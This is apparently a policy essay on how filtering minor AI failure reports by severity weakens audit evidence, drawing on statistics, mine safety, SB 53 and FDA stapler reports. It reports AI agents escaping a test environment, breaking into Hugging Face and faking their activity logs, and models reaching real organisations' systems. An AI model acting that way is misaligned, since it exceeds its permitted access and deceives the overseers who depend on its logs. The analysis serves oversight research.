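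A pass can also be strong evidence if the test separates sound models from unsound ones well. Kaur's example is an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsound models and 10% of sound ones. Surviving it once gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of soundness. If the campaign still succeeded against 90% of unsound models but also against 85% of sound ones, the ratio would be only 1.5.

A record that lacks weak evidence can lean either way. Triage by severity produces a clean record only if three things are true. First, passes must enter the record, individually or as a summary, while the filter removes minor failures. Second, severe failures must be rare enough that even an unsound model will probably have none in the period covered. If an unsound model caused a disaster every week, a severity filter would preserve the evidence an auditor needed. Third, readers must take the lack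 of recorded failures to mean that few occurred.

### What an empty log of severe incidents is worth

Severe failures may be very rare even in an unsound model. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses 1 in a million as an example of how often a well-trained model might respond unsafely to a prompt, and notes that testers who sample ten responses will probably not see an unsafe one.

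Suppose a sound model causes a severe incident in 1 session in a million and an unsound one does so ten times as often, in 1 session in 100,000. After 10,000 sessions, the chance of an empty log is 99.0% for the sound model and 90.5% for the unsound one, a ratio of 1.09. Seeing an empty log should therefore raise an auditor's confidence that the model is sound from 80% to only 81.4%.

The minor reports from the same sessions could together be stronger evidence. Suppose a sound model produces a minor failure in 1% of sessions and an unsound one in 1.2%. One such failure has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. But over 10,000 sessions, an unsound model will typically produce 120 of them and a sound one 100, and either total favors the correct conclusion by a factor of 6 or 7. The rates must be accurate and the failures independent for this to hold, and someone must have counted the minor failures.

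An empty log becomes much better evidence as the number of sessions grows. After a million sessions, it would favour soundness by about 8,100 to 1. By then, though, 63% of sound models would have had at least one severe incident. A log with exactly one incident would still favour soundness by 810 to 1, because an unsound model would typically have had ten. An auditor needs to know the number of sessions to interpret either log. Kaur looked for this kind of information in nine documents from leading developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

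Statisticians have a shortcut for cases in which nothing has gone wrong, called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from finding the rate p at which a run of n clean trials would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 clean sessions, the limit is 3 in 10,000. That is 30 times the unsound model's rate, so 10,000 sessions are far too few to rule that model out. Lowering the limit to the model's rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean sessions.

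The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed the event if it had happened. When researchers report no adverse events in a trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. If only a tenth of severe AI incidents reach the log, the ratio after a million sessions falls from 8,100 to 2.5.

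The trials must also be independent. Test prompts often come in families of near-copies. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts in each family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test is only as informative as one with about 29% as many independent prompts.

The limit isn't an estimate of how dangerous a model is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives a limit of 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old dye. If doctors initially expect the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and think it 95% likely that the risk is below 0.75%, the corresponding limit after 167 patients is only 0.11%. With so little data, the limit depends heavily on what the doctors believed beforehand. An auditor would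 have to make a similar judgment about how much a new model resembles its predecessor.

Using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the false-positive rate was 3 in 13,000, which would have implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the rate, which was lower, the chance was 5.3%. Similarly, an auditor who uses the upper limit for an AI monitor's false-alarm rate will be too quick to dismiss its first alarm.

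The rule applies to a kind of failure that testers have already thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to deal with failures they haven't thought of. Testers draw inputs at random until an upper limit on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure falls below a level they choose. They have to calculate the limit from the failures they observe, because without assumptions about the inputs, the number of tests alone can't guarantee a limit below 100%. A triaged record would be a poor basis for the calculation, because a kind of failure that the team saw and dropped would look like one that nobody had seen.

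### Whether minor failures predict severe ones

Dropping minor reports would matter less if they were unrelated to severe incidents. Safety engineers have argued about this connection since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published a ratio of 300 accidents without injury to 29 minor injuries and 1 major injury. Many took the ratio, usually drawn as a triangle, to mean that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so preventing the minor ones would also prevent the major ones.

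Fred Manuele, a prominent critic, questioned the ratio. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* recounts his point that Heinrich changed it in later editions without explanation. The original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. Manuele also argued that many deaths happen without any minor accidents beforehand. Other studies disagree about whether accidents have the same causes at every level of severity.

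Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the narrower claim that a mine with more minor events in one year is more likely to have a death in the next. Their data covered 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 and included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. The last column of the table shows the average rate of each event per 200,000 hours worked, first for mines that had a death the following year and then for those that did not.

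| Event | Change in the odds of a death next year, per extra event | Same, adjusted for hours worked and the other events | Rate before a year with a death, and before other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 | 0.05 and 0.03 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) | 3.62 and 1.70 |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) | 1.44 and 0.87 |
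| Near miss | × 1.08 | × 1.02 | 1.21 and 0.18 |

One disabling injury was a far stronger predictor than one near miss, as Heinrich's followers would expect. Between those extremes, however, injuries without lost days were stronger predictors than injuries with them. When Yorio and Moore instead grouped mines by the total days workers lost, Heinrich's triangle reappeared, so its existence depends partly on how one defines severity.

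*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) equates the effect of one disabling injury with that of about 83 near misses, apparently by dividing 663% by 8%. But odds ratios multiply, so 25 near misses would be enough (1.08^25 ≈ 6.8), or about 16 with the adjusted figures. The data also included nearly 14 times as many near misses as disabling injuries. A mine that recorded only disabling injuries would therefore have lost a good deal of its ability to predict deaths.

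The case for filtering by severity is even weaker when judged by rates, because the least severe events distinguished dangerous mines best. Near misses were almost seven times as frequent before a year with a death as before other years, while all three kinds of injury were only about twice as frequent.

Near misses and deaths had a different mix of causes. Roof falls made up 73% of the near misses but only 9% of the deaths, while vehicles and other powered haulage caused less than 1% of the near misses and 29% of the deaths. A mine's near-miss count may partly reflect whether it is underground, since nearly half the mines in the sample produced sand and gravel, usually from open pits with no roof. The model adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine. Near-miss counts would still help identify dangerous mines, but that wouldn't mean that preventing roof falls would prevent most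 deaths.

The near misses in these data were also serious. Mines had to report events such as roof falls, fires and hoist failures, which could easily have killed someone. These are more like an AI agent getting out of its test environment than a chatbot getting a date wrong. If the comparison with mines holds, triage teams that rate only the harm that occurred will drop some of their most informative reports, but the comparison gives little reason to expect every minor complaint to be as informative.

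## Where reports about AI failures are dropped

American mines have to report a roof fall even if it hurts nobody. AI developers can usually decide for themselves how to handle a harmless failure, and they do this in several steps. First, software or a person has to notice the failure and log it. An AI model or an employee then rates its severity, and staff read the reports rated most severe. Finally, the company works out whether it must tell a regulator and chooses whether to tell the public.

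Failures can drop out of the record at every step. If only half got through each of the four steps (noticing, rating, reading and publishing), about 6% would become public. An auditor who persuaded a company to publish every report its staff had read would still miss the failures that nobody noticed and those that got a low rating.

### Noticing and logging

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told California legislators how they look for failures (hearing transcript, CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Both companies use software to check risky requests as they arrive and to look for patterns of misuse afterwards. People couldn't do this unaided. OpenAI's witness said that investigating a single incident involved billions of actions by AI agents.

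That incident took up much of the hearing. In June and July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs of its own tests for anything similar. It found three cases in which someone had connected a test to the internet by mistake and the model had got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic already had the logs but had not checked them for this problem before.

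Three cases in 141,000 logs is 1 in 47,000. If staff had read a random 1% of the logs, they would have had only a 3% chance of finding any of the three. For an even chance, they would have had to read about 29,000 logs. Random reading is a good way to estimate how common minor failures are, but to find failures this rare, a developer needs a targeted search and has to know what to look for.

Noticing a problem may not be enough either. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the legislators that the company had seen similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. Those early signs would have been useful to an outside auditor in May, but by August they mainly helped to explain an attack that everyone already knew about.

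Some failures cause harm that the developer can't see. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a model that gives someone help with a weapon. The developer may have the whole conversation on file but not know what the person did next. A triage team that rates only confirmed harm would have to give this conversation a low score, even if the model had broken one of its most important rules.

Other harms are too gradual to produce a report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. They also cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude, which found a severe potential for disempowering the user in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Both companies had to measure a whole population of users or conversations to get these figures, because a person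 who is losing touch with reality is unlikely to file a complaint.

### Rating and reading

An AI model often gives the severity score, as OpenAI's monitor did for OpenAI staff's past coding tasks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic told the legislators how many reports people read in an ordinary week. Anthropic's figure of 141,000 logs and OpenAI's figure of billions of actions come from special searches after something had gone wrong, so they don't show what share of routine reports goes unread.

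In its pilot study, MIT had two experts and eight AI models rate the severity of ten incidents. The experts' initial agreement was only 0.31. They then discussed their differences and settled on a joint rating for each incident. Several of the models agreed with these joint ratings at least as well as the experts had initially agreed with each other.

This is a low standard, and the comparison probably makes the models look better than they are. The experts' joint ratings should contain fewer mistakes than either expert's first ratings, so they are easier to agree with. Each expert's first ratings might also have scored above 0.31 against the joint ratings.

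MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see whether its ratings changed. Averaged across all five classification tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the experts' level of agreement on severity, so a model can be right fairly often on average and still rate the same report differently from one run to the next.

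Such errors matter most near the cut-off. Suppose a team receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 deserve a 4 on a five-point scale, 150 deserve a 3 and the rest deserve less. The team reads only the reports that an AI model rates 4 or above. The model's rating is correct for 80% of reports, one point too high for 10% and one point too low for 10%.

| Deserved rating | Reports | Rated 4 or above | Rated below 4 |
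|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 3 | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| 1 or 2 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The model forwards 60 reports, a quarter of which aren't serious. If the team has time for only 50 and picks them at random from the 60, it can expect to read 37 or 38 of the 50 serious reports. An error rate that sounds tolerable, combined with the time limit, makes the team miss a quarter of the serious reports.

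A systematic error could be worse than random errors like these, which at least let a few less serious reports through. If the model underrates one kind of failure, such as emotional harm, it may reject every report of that kind, and the team will conclude that the failure doesn't happen. Running the model again won't reveal the mistake, because a consistent model will repeat it. Two human reviewers with different blind spots would be more likely to disagree, which might lead someone to look at the report again.

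MIT found a possible case of this when it asked the models to sort incidents by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance, although the experts agreed with each other moderately well (0.56). The researchers then had Opus 4.6 study the mistakes and suggest clearer instructions, and with these Opus matched the experts. But they wrote and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

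The severity scale can also exclude serious harm. Gomez and colleagues judged the Grok deepfakes to be a 4 or 5 overall, but when they applied numerical definitions of each level, the deepfakes didn't reach 4 in any single category of harm. Neither did a case about the psychological effects of chatbots. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no rule for combining the scores. A team with a cut-off of 4 could have dropped both cases even if it had rated every category correctly.

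Under their own criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, five of the ten test incidents qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, while three were discarded. In one of the three, somebody had failed to pass on a credible warning. Discarding it meant only that other countries didn't need to act, but the case shows how incident criteria can miss a failure of triage.

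### What California makes developers report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The last column of the table compares each with what OpenAI's agents did.

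| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Similar conduct, but no reported harm on this scale |
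| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Apparent loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

At the hearing, Snow said the incident "did not meet the threshold", and that the state knew about it and similar incidents only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that the act was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. In those statements, neither of them said which part of the definition the incident failed to meet.

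The main reason seems to be severity. The act's list of catastrophic conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The agents appear to have done both, but the harm was missing. If they had injured one person, the incident would probably have counted as a loss of control.

The deception category is harder to rule out. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The act exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, not their honesty. In the enacted text, only the deception category is limited to incidents outside an evaluation, although Mission Local describes that limit as applying to the reporting rules in general. The incident would therefore not have been excluded just because it happened during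 a test.

Whether the faked logs demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment. This category is the only one that depends on what an event reveals about a model rather than how much damage it did, so it comes closest to requiring strong evidence instead of severe harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow about the thresholds for computing power, spending, casualties and damage, but neither of them mentioned deception.

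A failure can also be exempt from reporting because of the model that caused it. SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and encourages reports about others. Anthropic's witness said that at least one of the models in the company's three cases was below the frontier. An incident with that model would not have been reportable under this law, however much harm it caused. The witness asked whether the threshold should be lower, now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

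Earlier versions of the bill were broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Under the final text, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury. If the act had covered every loss of control of a frontier model, OpenAI would have found it much harder to treat the incident as exempt.

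The changes also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. But another change broadened the definition of catastrophic risk. In July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a risk counted as catastrophic if it could cause over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final version keeps the damage figure but lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

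Because the damage must come from a single incident, smaller incidents can't be added together under the law. If the same flaw caused 1,000 separate incidents costing $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but none of them would reach the threshold for property damage. Gomez and colleagues explain that the EU, by contrast, requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer failures that share a cause, and that its thresholds include disruption to more than 100,000 clients and losses above €100,000.

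The developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. It must give its reasons when it reports one, but the act doesn't require it to explain why it decided that another incident didn't qualify. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review the reports that developers send. It may also review reports that the public submits through the portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but the public would rarely know about a failure inside a company's test environment.

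The practical argument for a high threshold is that a state office that received every minor failure would have the same problem as the developers and would need its own filter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. But the present threshold is so high that the state may learn very little from whether a developer reports an incident. Suppose an unsound model has a 2% chance of causing a reportable incident in a given year and a sound one has a 0.2% chance. A year without a reportable incident is then only 1.02 times as likely with a sound model as with an unsound one.

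Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and gave no number.

### The other laws, and California's proposed changes

New York and Illinois have also passed laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois law as very similar in scope and substance to California's, except that Illinois also requires third-party audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* treats the Illinois law as substantially modelled on the other two, including its duty to report critical safety incidents to state regulators.

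Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, according to Capitol News Illinois. The outlet says the duty covers incidents that "could cause harm", which would be wider than most of California's definition. But if the law firms are right about how similar the laws are, regulators will get the same kinds of report sooner, and an incident that falls outside one state's law will often fall outside all three.

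The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. The wording of California's definition therefore matters more than it would if the law applied in only one state.

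Gomez and colleagues find that all four kinds of "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act also require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. A separate code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models should report incidents.

The European definition is much less precise than California's. It covers harms including serious harm to a person's health, but sets no measurable threshold for "serious". A developer could therefore report far more than it would in California, or decide that very little qualified. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's exact figures can exclude serious harms. A data breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall well short of both 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage.

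The Hugging Face incident has created pressure to change California's law. By late August, OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen SB 53, an act it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

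In November 2026, California Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarises them. Under these recommendations, the state would expand incident reporting, set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

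These are not yet law. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The summary doesn't specify which incidents the expanded rules would cover. Lowering the damage threshold from $1 billion to $10 million would catch more incidents but could still miss one like the Hugging Face incident, where the damage was not the most worrying part. Removing the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category would cover such an incident, as well as some near misses, which Californian developers mostly don't have to report now.

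### What reaches the public

When a developer reports an incident to California, SB 53 exempts the report from public records requests. The state may share the report with the legislature and the governor, but may first remove information that companies consider trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary for both. The summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so it is unlikely to help an auditor who wants to know about a particular model.

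This secrecy makes failures harder to detect. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had made its incident public. If OpenAI had reported the incident only to the state, Anthropic might never have heard of it. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention other developers. There are good reasons to keep some details private, especially those that would help attackers, but a short description of the problem might have been enough to prompt Anthropic's search.

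Even voluntary disclosure can be selective. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate the incident. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Their report could be accurate and still leave out much of what an auditor would need to judge the company's triage.

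For most models, the system card is the main public record. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and lets them do so in a system card. The law doesn't require them to publish how many failure reports they received or what happened to the minor ones. Developers may also remove material to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

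The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A card that left out minor failures because nobody had time to read the reports would probably fall within that exception. The law is therefore better suited to catching lies than mistakes that a developer's own staff believe because the relevant reports were filtered out.

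System cards have other gaps. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that developers' reports on new models often omit basic details of how the tests worked. They also note that some developers have published results only for models with safeguards, which can understate how dangerous a model would be if someone got round the safeguards. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests with reduced safeguards, which a card covering only fully protected models would have left out.

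OpenAI's witness made the opposite point, that those conditions don't represent normal use. Both points are reasonable. The failure is stronger evidence about the underlying model than about the product customers use, so an auditor needs to know which of the two a test result describes.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that some have tested several variants of a model on general benchmarks, and they worry that similar practices could spread to safety tests. In the earlier example, 90% of sound models and 60% of unsound ones pass the test, so a pass has a ratio of 1.5. Suppose a developer tests three variants and publishes only the best result. If the three results are independent, the chance of having a pass to publish rises to 99.9% when the variants are sound and 93.6% when they are unsound. The ratio for the published pass is then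 less than 1.07.

To make such reports easier to check, McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and drew up a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers should state the number of test questions and runs, the exact version of the model, the safeguards in use, what results would have changed their conclusions, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. With these details, an auditor could judge much better how strong a published result is. But the standard's summary checklist has no item for tests that the developer ran but didn't report, so a card could satisfy the whole checklist and still be one-sided.

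Documentation for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is often less detailed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter, and 75.2% of the models had some information specifically about safety. Much of this information was general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't describe the failures developers had seen or how they had tested for them.

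The contents of a model card depended mainly on who had developed the model, and more popular models were not documented more thoroughly. The number of failures in a card may therefore reflect the developer's habits more than the model's behaviour. An auditor who compared two models by their failure counts could easily prefer the one whose developer had recorded less.

Journalists sometimes reveal failures that developers haven't disclosed. Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which AI agents had taken over a German website. Nobody had disclosed the connection before, and SB 53 didn't cover the incident. But journalists are selective too, because a hijacked website makes a better story than a thousand minor errors.

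## What happened in other fields that filtered out minor reports

Regulators, hospitals and engineers had to deal with too many minor reports long before AI developers did. In some cases, people later reviewed the evidence they had set aside, so we can see what difference it made.

### Surgical staplers and the FDA's hidden reports

In the late 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had about 15 staff to review the thousands of reports of medical device injuries and malfunctions it received every month. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, recalls in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that many reports were so similar that reviewing them one by one was "mind-numbing".

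The agency responded with the Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which ran from 1997 to 2019. A manufacturer could ask for an exemption for a well-known problem with a particular device, and then send the FDA a regular spreadsheet of such events instead of a separate report on each. In *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, counts 108 exemptions and explains that the programme let reviewers concentrate on new and poorly understood risks.

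This filter selected reports mainly for novelty, which is sensible for finding out whether a problem exists. The thousandth report of a jammed surgical stapler adds almost no evidence that staplers can jam, but it does help show how often they jam, which a surgeon choosing one would want to know.

Serious injuries could go into the spreadsheets, but deaths could not, except for some sudden deaths among patients who had received certain heart valves at least five years earlier. KFF Health News later found 176 deaths in the files, about a third of which fell outside that exception.

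The FDA did not publish the spreadsheets until June 2019. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the spreadsheets' format was incompatible with the public database. They contained over six million records, some of which updated earlier ones.

Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue inside the body, became the best-known example. After one locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. For 2016, the public database listed 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden files listed nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The public number would probably have been about as low even if the staplers had malfunctioned a tenth as often.

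The contrast is less extreme when reports filed under "staples" are included. According to *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, experts told KFF Health News that the two categories were different names for the same problem. In March 2019, the FDA published a count of individual reports for both categories. Two months later, it gave its advisers a total that included the hidden reports. ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* breaks that total down by severity.

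| | Individual reports, January 2011 to March 2018 | All reports, 2011 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 366 | 412 |
| Serious injuries | Over 9,000 | 11,181 |
| Malfunctions | Over 32,000 | 98,404 |
| Total | Over 41,000 | 109,997 |

The second column covers nine more months, but most of the increase comes from more than 56,000 reports that the FDA had not disclosed before. The number of malfunctions tripled, while the number of deaths rose by only an eighth. Anyone who had searched under both names could already have found hundreds of deaths, but not how common malfunctions were.

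The filter also distorted comparisons between manufacturers. Medtronic, the market leader, used the exemptions for staplers, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it did not. A hospital comparing their public reports would have missed many of Medtronic's malfunctions. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print only the public reports and use them to persuade a doctor to switch products.

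Ending the exemption created the opposite problem. Medtronic publicly reported 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. Someone who didn't know about the exemption might have concluded that Medtronic's staples had become much more dangerous.

No single correction would have fixed the public counts, because the share of hidden reports varied by device. *Revealing the scope of surgical device malfunctions*, a 2021 comparison of the two databases, found 28% of malfunction reports for general surgery devices in the hidden files. For staplers and staples, the hidden share was about half, according to FDA figures. Other exemptions combined reports instead of hiding them. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the organs, could file one public injury report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits. One spreadsheet listed 1,175 patients, who would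 have appeared as a single report in a count of public reports.

It is hard to tell how much the hidden reports changed policy. In April 2019, the FDA proposed moving internal staplers out of its lowest-risk class and requiring a review before new ones went on sale. A panel of experts unanimously agreed in May, and the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) put the change into effect. But the agency had the hidden reports all along, and it made its proposal before publishing the full total. The deaths already in the public database may have been enough to prompt the change.

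Publication may still have mattered for a legal reason. According to the FDA's order, the scientific evidence behind a reclassification must be publicly available. The agency could hardly have relied on the summary reports while it kept them private.

The release included more than 350,000 reports about breast implants and more than 2 million about dental implants, according to ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports*. These reports did not show that the devices were unsafe. An FDA spokesman said the dental figure was to be expected for such a common device. The agency also warns that nobody can calculate rates from these reports, because many events go unreported and the reports don't show how often people use each device.

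ECRI, a non-profit organisation that investigates device accidents, says stapler problems are rare relative to the number of uses. In most of the cases it studied, the stapler had worked as intended but someone had misused it, for example by clamping it on tissue that was too thick. Even the combined databases were incomplete. MedTech Dive reports that the surgeon Alexander Krupnick, an FDA panellist, would sometimes "chew out" the manufacturer's sales representative instead of reporting a malfunction.

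The FDA still lets manufacturers summarise malfunctions for many kinds of device, but it now publishes the summaries and requires separate reports for deaths and serious injuries.

### Low-harm reports in England and Wales

The National Reporting and Learning System began in 2003 as a voluntary scheme for the health service in England and Wales to report anything that had harmed a patient or could have. *How were patient safety incidents responded to* describes the system's purpose as learning from incidents and sharing the lessons through national safety alerts. By most accounts, the national reviewers individually read reports of death and severe harm, but not most low-harm reports.

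*Characterising the nature of primary care patient safety incident reports* covers 13,699 reports from general practice, of which 996 (7.3%) involved moderate harm, severe harm or death. A reviewer who read only those 996 would leave the other 12,703 unread, and one who read only the reports of severe harm or death would leave even more.

Suppose two drugs have similar packaging, and surgeries around the country have filed 10 reports of mix-ups. If each report has the average 7.3% chance of involving at least moderate harm, there is a 47% chance that none of the 10 does, in which case the reviewer would read nothing about the problem. That chance falls to 22% after 20 reports and to 5% after 40. A severity filter mostly delays the discovery of a hazard like this one, but a hazard that rarely causes serious harm could go unnoticed for much longer.

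This problem differs from the one with the staplers because the low-harm reports stayed in the database, where researchers could study them, and the health service published regular figures on reported incidents. The filter could therefore do little to make a hospital look safer than it was. But the reviewers missed the detail in the reports they didn't read, including possible causes that several surgeries had each seen only once.

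The number of reports is not a simple measure of danger. A hospital that reports twice as many incidents as its neighbour may be more dangerous, or its staff may just be more willing to report. NHS England's *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2020) states that reporting is kept largely voluntary to encourage openness and continual increases in reporting.

The general-practice study comes closest to a second review of these reports, but it does not show what would have happened if the national reviewers had read them all. This case is therefore weaker evidence of a filter's effects than the stapler case. It does suggest that sorting reports by severity need not produce a clean record if the minor ones are still counted.

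### Why aviation's minor reports stay useful

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Two expert analysts do a first reading of every report within three to five days, according to NASA (2021).

The aviation system received 219,092 reports between 2008 and 2011, or about 1,050 a week, which is similar to the imagined AI team's 1,000. A developer could read every user complaint at that scale if it were willing to employ enough people. Reading everything wouldn't work for automated logs on the scale of the billions of agent actions that OpenAI investigated after the Hugging Face incident.

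The aviation system filters reports after someone has read them. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, analysts choose subjectively which reports to put in the full database with the reporter's own account. The system keeps some coded data, such as the type of problem, for every report, including those they don't choose. A cluster of similar minor events can therefore show up in the counts even if no single event seemed worth a full entry.

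These counts matter because the system looks for patterns. NASA (2021) says in a presentation on the system that safety issues are sometimes "weak signals" and that understanding them can require large volumes of data. Analysts also match reports about the same event. Otherwise, accounts of one near miss from two pilots and a controller could look like three separate near misses.

Few reports lead directly to a warning. NASA issues about 120 to 160 alerts and notices a year, which would be roughly one for every 340 to 460 reports at the 2008 to 2011 volume. A triage team judged only by its warnings might regard the other reports as a waste of time, although those reports allow analysts to recognise a recurring problem.

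The system also depends on people continuing to report harmless incidents that nobody else may have noticed. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report an incident within 10 days, and it isn't allowed to ask NASA who they are. Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for a voluntary system run by a body other than the regulator, and argue that NASA's lack of power over airlines helped people trust it. An AI developer that collects reports about its own model doesn't have that independence.

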